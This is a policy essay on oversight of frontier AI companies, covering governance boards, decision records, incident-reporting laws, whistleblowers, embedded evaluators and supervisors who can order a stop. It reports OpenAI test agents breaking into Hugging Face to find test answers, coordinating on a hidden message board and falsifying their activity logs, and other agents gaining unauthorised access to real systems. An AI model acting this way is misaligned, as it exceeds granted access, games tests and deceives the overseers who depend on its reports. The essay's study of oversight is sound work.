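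Founders defend such arrangements as protection from investors who want quick returns. A safety-minded founder could use the votes to delay a profitable release, but one who had lost interest in safety could use them to dismiss anyone who objected. Investors show little sign of refusing to buy shares on these terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those returns don't measure harm to outsiders, but they help explain why shareholders accept so little say.

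### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2019, after several crises, Meta launched the Oversight Board, an unusual body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Meta must comply when the Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, but it may refuse the Board's wider recommendations. The Board cannot dismiss an executive or hold back a product.

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by the Board, and report that Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Board calculated that percentage itself, counting minor and major recommendations equally. Meta has let the Board decide hundreds of individual cases but kept the largest decisions for itself. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on speech in January 2025,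 the Board complained that the company had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure.

Yoshino and Lemos admit that the Board is far from perfect, but they think AI companies should copy its main features. They want an outside body to rule on specific company decisions. Some rulings would be binding, and the company would have to respond publicly to the rest. The body's funding should be irrevocable, and its members should come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms that end early only for misconduct or a similar cause. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, serve one-year terms. The body should judge by standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient, such as international human rights law or commitments the company has already made. It should also publish its reasons so that outsiders can criticise them and later decisions can build on them.

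Publishing reasons would have answered part of Landemore and Tasioulas's complaint about OpenAI's old board, and irrevocable funding would remove the simplest way to punish an overseer. The other features are harder to transfer. Human rights law gives much more guidance on whether a company may delete a speech than on whether a model is too dangerous to release. Meta can restore a post it deleted by mistake, but some AI releases are permanent, so an AI version of the Board would often have to rule quickly, before the release. Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to control its own membership, which would make it hard for the company to capture but also hard for anyone to correct if it went wrong. Narrow cases and published reasons limit that danger, but a board with authority over every major release would need stronger limits than one that rules on individual posts.

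### A named person for each decision

An overseer also needs to know who decided what. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an AI company write a record before it acts on any consequential decision. The record names the people who supplied the evidence, the people who challenged the decision and the person who made it. It also includes the objections and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and staff later add what happened. An outside supervisor reads the full record. The public gets a summary that names the person responsible and anyone who overrode a warning, and discloses whether anyone objected. The supervisor keeps objectors' names confidential so that junior employees can object without reprisal. The company may withhold details only for a stated reason and period, and military programmes may classify a record's contents but not its existence.

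Suppose a tester warns that a new model gives useful help to computer criminals, and a vice-president releases it anyway because a rival is about to launch. Today, investigators might find only that "the company" had judged the risk acceptable. With the record, they could ask the vice-president why the warning did not change the decision. If the vice-president had a good reason, he or she could also use the record as a defence if the release turned out badly.

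For the proposal to work, the objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead, and the company must not punish anyone for objecting. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory. The objection has to come before the decision, because recording it afterwards shows only that the company listened. The person named has to be senior, and the company must not be able to erase the trail by replacing that person. A serious accident, or a sign that the process failed, should lead to a public review that judges how the person decided, regardless of the result. Otherwise managers will avoid risky decisions, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

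The same record would cover AI agents, programs that keep carrying out an instruction long after someone gives it. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line statement of purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. In a 2026 survey for a company that sells control tools, 82 per cent of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, though Rosenbacke and colleagues call the survey rough. A separate system would log what each agent did, because OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs during the incidents of summer 2026.

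A company could start keeping such records now, and its directors could read them before any outside supervisor existed. The records would give a safety committee much better information than OpenAI's board had in 2023. But executives who expect investigators to read the records may settle the real question privately first, then write up a tidier version. An overseer who only reads the file would miss this, but might catch it by also interviewing the tester.

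### What insiders know and what they stand to lose

The main weakness of internal checks is that insiders need the company's money and goodwill. Employees who raise an alarm may reduce the value of their own and their colleagues' shares. The Tech Portal reported that when Anthropic went public, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Bad news about a model during those months would have cost nearly everyone at the company money.

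Directors face a similar problem on behalf of the whole company. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and other purchases at about $895 billion, with almost $70 billion due within a year, against $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. If the board halted the company's best-selling model for six months, the company would still owe those payments. Trustees with no shares don't face the personal temptation, but they rely on executives for information and have to work with directors who are responsible for meeting the company's commitments.

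Defenders of internal checks reply that only insiders see enough of what a company does, and see it soon enough. Amodei supports legislation but thinks the process is slow. Anthropic's review of its own tests offers some evidence that insiders can find what outsiders cannot. In the summer of 2026, the company searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. An outsider who depended on published reports could not have made that search. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic made it after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, so having access to the evidence had not been enough to make Anthropic's staff look for it.

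## Incident reports, public disclosure and whistleblowers

People outside an AI company can respond to a dangerous event only if they hear about it. Someone inside has to notice the event, staff have to judge its severity, and the company or an employee has to tell an authority or the public. This process can fail at any step, as it did before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

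### Who knew what in the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to break in. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

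| Date | Who learned what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to agents that were exchanging messages and moving through the network | They advised that the test could continue |
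| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, security staff found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew of; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | It also went to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the announcement | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
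| 19 July | A new alert showed OpenAI unusual activity on its own systems | It began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20 July | The two companies found that they were tracing the same stolen credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | The public learned of OpenAI's part | OpenAI published a statement |

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in about eight weeks after the sighting in May and told the public one day later, so almost all of the delay came from failing to recognise the problem. The on-call staff may have had an innocent explanation for the activity, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

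*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account, written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. It draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the sighting in May and the days in July when OpenAI worked out what had happened. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess its safeguards or how well it had investigated the incident. They could establish a good deal about the agents, about 1,200 of which found the message board and 700 of which joined the attack, but the public still depends largely on OpenAI to learn what people there knew.

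Prosecutors can demand more than invited researchers can. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation. Subpoenas can be used to obtain internal messages about who decided what, though they come after the harm. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

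### Why the law probably required no report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after somebody steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

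Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident had not met the threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached the same conclusion, more tentatively, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but doubted that a break-in with little financial damage and no injuries showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Both judgements came before METR and Redwood reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes deception easier to prove but doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk.

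KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason, that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

Their main complaint is that the law requires a company to report only once it knows that its model was deceptive and dangerous, although officials want reports partly to find that out. The report can also contain very little. The text that the California Legislature passed requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. An official who read such a report would not learn that staff had seen similar behaviour two months before.

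New York's RAISE Act, which the state will enforce from January 2027, uses the same definition of an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains how the act's other terms differ. The European Union's AI Act imposes a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with the same definition | Serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure |
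| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has happened; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Without undue delay |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
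| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Exempt from public disclosure; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets but can share information with countries that agree to keep it confidential |

A shorter deadline would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public a day after making the connection. New York's deadline is better designed than California's because it runs from when a company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A court could therefore decide that it started with an alert that staff misread, which gives executives a reason to have someone senior review such alerts. But the deadline applies only to incidents that fit the narrow definition.

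The American penalties are small. In California, only developers with revenue above $500 million a year can be fined for failing to report, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Executives might worry more about publicity, but the reports are kept secret.

SB 53 also requires some disclosure when nothing has gone wrong. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may remove sensitive passages if they describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the law would not have required a public report on it. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal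 use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Arnold and Llerena would require a report when a model does something unexpected, shows an advanced ability in a dangerous field, or gets past a safeguard, even if nobody has been harmed. The company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had the problem under control, and officials could investigate if the details were inadequate. The obvious drawback is the number of reports. METR has found that AI models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and an office that received a report of every attempt might miss the one that mattered. Reporting minor events in periodic summaries would help. A minimum standard for testing would also help,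 because a company that must report whatever its tests find can otherwise protect itself by testing less.

OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request might be sincere, but a stricter law would also subject OpenAI's competitors to the scrutiny that the company has already faced.

### The federal demand of October 2026

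President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on federal AI policy, on 4 October 2026. In mid-October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate corrections or a failure to take responsibility. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, at its first official meeting on 15 October, the group planned a system for laboratories to warn the government early of break-ins and similar events, but did not discuss any new laws or rules.

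Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, based the approach on the voluntary White House Accord. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reports. He cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and keep it from happening again. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to make its recommendations.

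A company that wants government contracts may well obey a demand even if no law backs it. But it can't tell in advance what counts as late or inadequate, because officials decide that afterwards. They could excuse a friendly company and punish a critic for the same delay, and the critic would have no written rule to cite. A statute with a clear deadline would give officials less room for favouritism, even if its penalty were weak.

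### What disclosure gives to attackers and rivals

Companies reasonably fear that a detailed incident report will teach criminals how to repeat the attack and show competitors how their systems work. But different readers need different details. OpenAI told JFrog, whose software its agents had exploited, about one flaw on 6 July, and published its technical report seven weeks later. JFrog needed to know exactly what was wrong with its code, and Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had taken. The public mainly needed to know what had happened, who was harmed, when staff first noticed and what they decided, and those facts are of almost no use to an attacker.

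Rosenbacke and colleagues propose tiered disclosure for company decisions, in which a supervisor reads everything and the public gets a summary. The same rule would suit incidents. But rivals can learn even from a summary that a model is capable of something new, and a company can withhold embarrassing facts by calling them sensitive. An outside official should therefore be able to reject the company's reasons for withholding something.

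Secrecy also harms safety. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its test records, and Meta also later disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. A confidential report to California officials would have had that effect only if they had passed on the warning. Arnold and Llerena add that within days, outside experts, including employees of rival companies, asked many of the most useful questions about the incident.

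Voluntary disclosure, however, penalises companies for being candid. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to such failures, and that other companies' silence did not mean that nothing had happened. Even these two may not have disclosed everything. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. If every laboratory had to disclose its failures, the candid ones would no longer look uniquely dangerous.

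### What a government gains from secret reports

If all incident reports go to one government office and nobody else sees them, that office learns which models can break into protected systems and which software flaws nobody has fixed. An intelligence agency might prefer to use such a flaw rather than have it repaired. The office also learns before investors do which companies are in trouble, and an official could threaten to publish a report unless a company cooperated on something unrelated. Officials could also hide that they had ignored a serious warning.

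The federal plans deserve particular scrutiny on this point because Emil Michael, the official who is to build the reporting system, is an undersecretary at the Pentagon, Anthropic's opponent in court. Reports about companies would also reveal little about how the government itself uses AI. SB 53, for instance, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

The simplest protection is to send each report to more than one recipient. A state office that has also read it can object if federal officials bury it or use it as a threat. Yet SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, even if that rule doesn't require any report to the state. New York may also accept federal standards. This would spare companies some paperwork, but it could leave the federal government as the only one reading the reports. California could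 avoid this by requiring a copy of each report.

Legislators and the public also need enough information to see whether officials acted on a report. California's yearly summary will anonymize and combine incidents, which may make it uninformative with so few companies at the frontier. A public log could list the date of each report, the type of incident and the date officials closed the case, with a fixed date for releasing the remaining details. Officials could postpone that release for a stated reason, but they could not conceal that an incident had happened.

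### Who can speak when the company does not

Employees can sometimes disclose facts that their employer would rather keep secret. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable grounds for believing what they report, but don't have to prove it. The company may not punish them or enforce a contract that forbids such a report, and large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

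Many people who might notice a problem fall outside that group. The duties of an engineer who trains models, or a contractor who maintains the servers, may not include safety. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, but a dangerous practice can be legal. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection, although New York's general labour law covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

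Confidentiality agreements still matter most when an employee wants to go to the press. Since 2016, federal trade-secrets law has allowed people to reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it gives no similar immunity to someone who posts the same document online. Companies can also make employees' money conditional on their silence. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice only after the news site Vox exposed it.

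A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or violations to regulators, Congress or their superiors. It would also stop employers from using contracts to take that protection away. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

The best-known dissent of 2026 did not depend on any of these protections. In July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter calling for slower development, and more than 1,000 employees had signed it by September. Signing together is safer than speaking alone, because a laboratory can hardly fire hundreds of researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. Jacob Coxon took the greater risk of speaking alone. He resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years working on the early training of models there and at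 OpenAI, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Some researchers who stayed agreed with parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

Coxon probably would not have counted as a protected employee under SB 53, since his job was to train models. The law also does not cover disclosures to the public, which is how he made his case. He could speak fairly freely because he gave a judgement about the companies and did not publish their documents. That also limited what others could do with his warning, because a regulator cannot investigate an opinion the way it can investigate a dated record of an ignored alert. Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to rely on employees to find out that something is wrong. An outsider with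 a right to read the records could check such a warning without asking anyone to risk a career.

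## Independent auditors and supervisors who can order a stop

Outsiders with a right to see inside an AI company may be auditors, embedded evaluators or supervisors. An auditor examines the company for a set purpose and reports the result. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. A supervisor examines the company continuously and, unlike the other two, can order it to act or stop.

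| | Auditor | Embedded evaluator | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the company | The company, or the evaluator's own donors | The state, or a levy on the whole industry |
| Who appoints | The company | The company | The state or an independent body |
| What it sees | Records relevant to the audit | Internal systems and staff, within contractual limits | Whatever it needs, at any time |
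| What it may publish | A formal opinion | Its findings, minus what the company redacts | What the law allows, often very little |
| What it can stop | Nothing | Nothing | Any activity its mandate covers |

Auditors and evaluators can still hurt a company, but only if someone else reacts. For example, lenders may call in their loans if an auditor refuses to sign the accounts.

### Anthropic's evaluators

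On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI the same day. No law required either promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the evidence, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

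The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses, which seems to rule Accenture out.

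In October, Anthropic gave much fuller access to METR, the nonprofit whose staff had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly but can't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

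Publicity may have improved METR's terms. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open.

Six people may be too few even with good terms. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and have been examined for decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

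METR had begun studying Anthropic before the September pledge, under a separate arrangement. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

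Outsiders cannot properly check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts this limitation in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argues that the missing details would show rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, though a laboratory could use it to justify hiding almost anything about how it works. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the redacted evidence.

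### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for attempts by models to undermine the means of controlling them, during training, testing and internal use.
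- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It will also test how well OpenAI monitors its models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will monitor training and help fix faults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers.

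These terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. Within the chosen training run, however, METR can set its own priorities.

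Employees are the hardest source for evaluators to reach. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An on-call engineer who had seen an alert like the one of 27 June might therefore have been unable to raise it with Apollo in confidence. The evaluators also cannot read Slack, where employees message each other. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

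Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement because OpenAI entered it voluntarily, but notes that the company presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

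Under its contract, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This is an important gap, but Transluce will partly make up for it by giving its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release.

Neither Transluce nor METR takes payment for these assessments. METR relies on donations and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to invite it back. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, asks how companies will select these supposedly independent evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team.

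### Audits required by law

When audits are voluntary, a company can stop inviting auditors after an unwelcome report. SB 315 in Illinois, one of the transparency bills that Anthropic backed according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, provides for annual independent audits from 2028, so outsiders should return every year regardless of what they reported before. Annual audits would do less to prevent a bad release, because a company can train and release several models between audits.

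Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should check AI systems. As introduced, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct. An early version of SB 813 had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court if a model caused harm. This could give developers a financial reason to seek an outside check. It would also give them a reason to look for the least demanding certifier, and make it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation.

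### How bank supervisors work

Amodei offered bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that his plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank's supervisor gets its money from the state or a levy, so the bank can't cut off funding after a disagreement. The supervisor can also escalate in steps that everyone knows in advance, from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally freeze a product, block a dividend, make the bank raise more capital or withdraw its licence.

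Supervisors spend nearly all their time on milder measures, such as questions and warnings, but these depend on the power to order a stop. A bank can safely ignore a warning if it expects no order to follow. An embedded evaluator at an AI company can ask questions and publish a warning, but can't order the company to stop.

Bank supervision began without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its own members when rumours spread. It published its findings and suspended or expelled members that failed the examination. Legislation later replaced this arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that supervision of AI companies will also begin with a contract and later be required by statute.

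The comparison has limits. Bank supervisors have agreed measures to work with, such as how much capital a bank holds against its loans, but nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous a model is. Banks also get benefits in return for being supervised, including access to emergency loans from the central bank, and AI companies get no such benefit. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect customers to provide one, since a hospital could more easily defend using a model that had been independently checked. Some hospitals may think this way, but Anthropic and OpenAI have grown very quickly without a supervisor.

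### A contract with a stop in it

Under their proposal, all participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay a supervisory team inside each laboratory. If five laboratories contributed equally and one left in anger, the supervisors would lose a fifth of their income instead of all of it. But if contributions were based on revenue, one or two companies might supply most of the money and could still pressure the supervisors.

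A supervisor with a concern would take it first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the top would be a power to stop a few things on a published list:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test them.

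The person who can order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. The contract would set out what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. An emergency stop would be short, only the independent body could extend it, and the company would have a fast appeal. There is a precedent for this independence at NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts.

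A laboratory that signed alone would risk falling behind its competitors, so the stops would take effect only after an agreed number had signed. Even then, a company could withdraw when a stop threatened years of work, which is when the contract would matter most. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business. They concede that this would bind only willing companies, and that lasting oversight needs a law with licences and sanctions. The fixed costs of supervision are another problem, because the largest laboratories can afford them most easily and smaller ones might not keep up.

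### Time to build and time to check

An order to stop is of little use if the supervisor learns about a danger after the company has moved on to the next model. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each laboratory to publish a time to build and a time to check for every new generation of model. The first runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that an independent body has defined in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

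If a laboratory speeds up building models but not checking them, it may accumulate "review debt", meaning that it starts on the next model while serious questions about the last one are still open. Each laboratory would therefore also publish a rule listing the checks it must finish before it takes the next major step.

Comparing how long a model takes to build with how long it takes to review can reveal trouble, but it doesn't measure safety. The length of a review doesn't determine whether it finds the main danger. There is also no reason checking must take less time than training, and better chips could shorten the building time without making the model more dangerous. Companies could also start the building clock late or define the review so narrowly that it is easy to finish, so the supervisor would time both stages and keep the raw logs.

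Checking faster can make the checks worse. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. A laboratory that relied on such tools could report a very short time to check even if its checks were poor.

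The two numbers can also look acceptable while the backlog of unchecked models grows, because laboratories can work on several models at once. Suppose a model takes nine months to build and four to check, but the company finishes a new one every three months. A single review team checking them in order falls another month behind with each model. It reports on the first model four months after that model is finished, but on the fifth model eight months after, when the company has already finished two more. A second team would prevent the backlog without changing either number. Laboratories should therefore also publish the interval between models.

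### Enron, Boeing and Credit Suisse

Arthur Andersen signed Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it, even though the firm had many other clients and a reputation to protect. The risk to the whole firm may not have mattered much to the people who dealt with Enron every day and stood to lose its business. Paying the auditor from a pooled fund would have removed the direct payment. METR and Transluce avoid direct payment by working unpaid, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

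The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and this was a bigger weakness than payment. The regulator could refuse to approve an aircraft, which is as strong a stop power as anyone proposes for AI, but such a power does little good if its holder knows only what the company chooses to test. An AI supervisor would repeat the mistake if it read a laboratory's test results and never ran its own tests. Transluce's work at OpenAI partly avoids this, because Transluce examines whether the company's tests would catch a deceptive model and can also use some of its own tools.

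Credit Suisse's supervisor was independent but never used its strongest power. It may have hesitated partly because closing a bank of that size could set off the panic that supervision exists to prevent. An AI supervisor that could only shut down a whole laboratory would probably hesitate too. Smaller stops are easier to use, such as suspending one feature or keeping agents off the internet for two weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that the supervisor record every decision not to act, so that others can question it later.

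These cases come to mind because they are famous disasters. They can show how a design fails but not how often, because few people hear about the frauds that auditors prevent or the troubled banks that supervisors fix.

### Letting companies choose a licensed supervisor

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would decide what results it wants and license private supervisors to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy supervision from one of these firms but could choose which. The government would check the supervisors and could take away their licences. A United Nations scientific panel on AI has listed the idea among its options, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

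Private supervisors could solve governments' difficulty in hiring people who understand frontier models. They could pay more than governments and would have a reason to find quicker and cheaper ways to check a model. The government would have the easier job of overseeing the supervisors.

The main worry is that companies would choose the mildest supervisor. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that sold complicated bonds paid the agencies that rated them and could switch to a more generous one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of a supervisor losing its licence to prevent this, but how well this works depends on how many clients the supervisor has.

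Suppose a supervisor will certainly lose a client if it is strict, and will lose its licence only if the government catches it being lenient. With a hundred clients of equal size, strictness costs it 1 per cent of its income, so leniency is more profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below 1 per cent. With five clients, leniency is more profitable whenever that chance is below 20 per cent. With a single client, the supervisor loses all its income by being strict, so leniency is more profitable unless the government is certain to catch it. Since only about five organisations build the most capable models, most of their supervisors would have only one or two of them as clients.

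The government could instead assign supervisors to companies, or forbid companies from switching supervisors after a bad report. Either rule would weaken the competition that makes the idea attractive, but supervisors could still compete for the licence. The government would also have to recognise poor supervision. It can judge factory supervisors by counting accidents, but it can't wait for several AI catastrophes to find out which supervisor was too lenient.

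### When a few evaluators become gatekeepers

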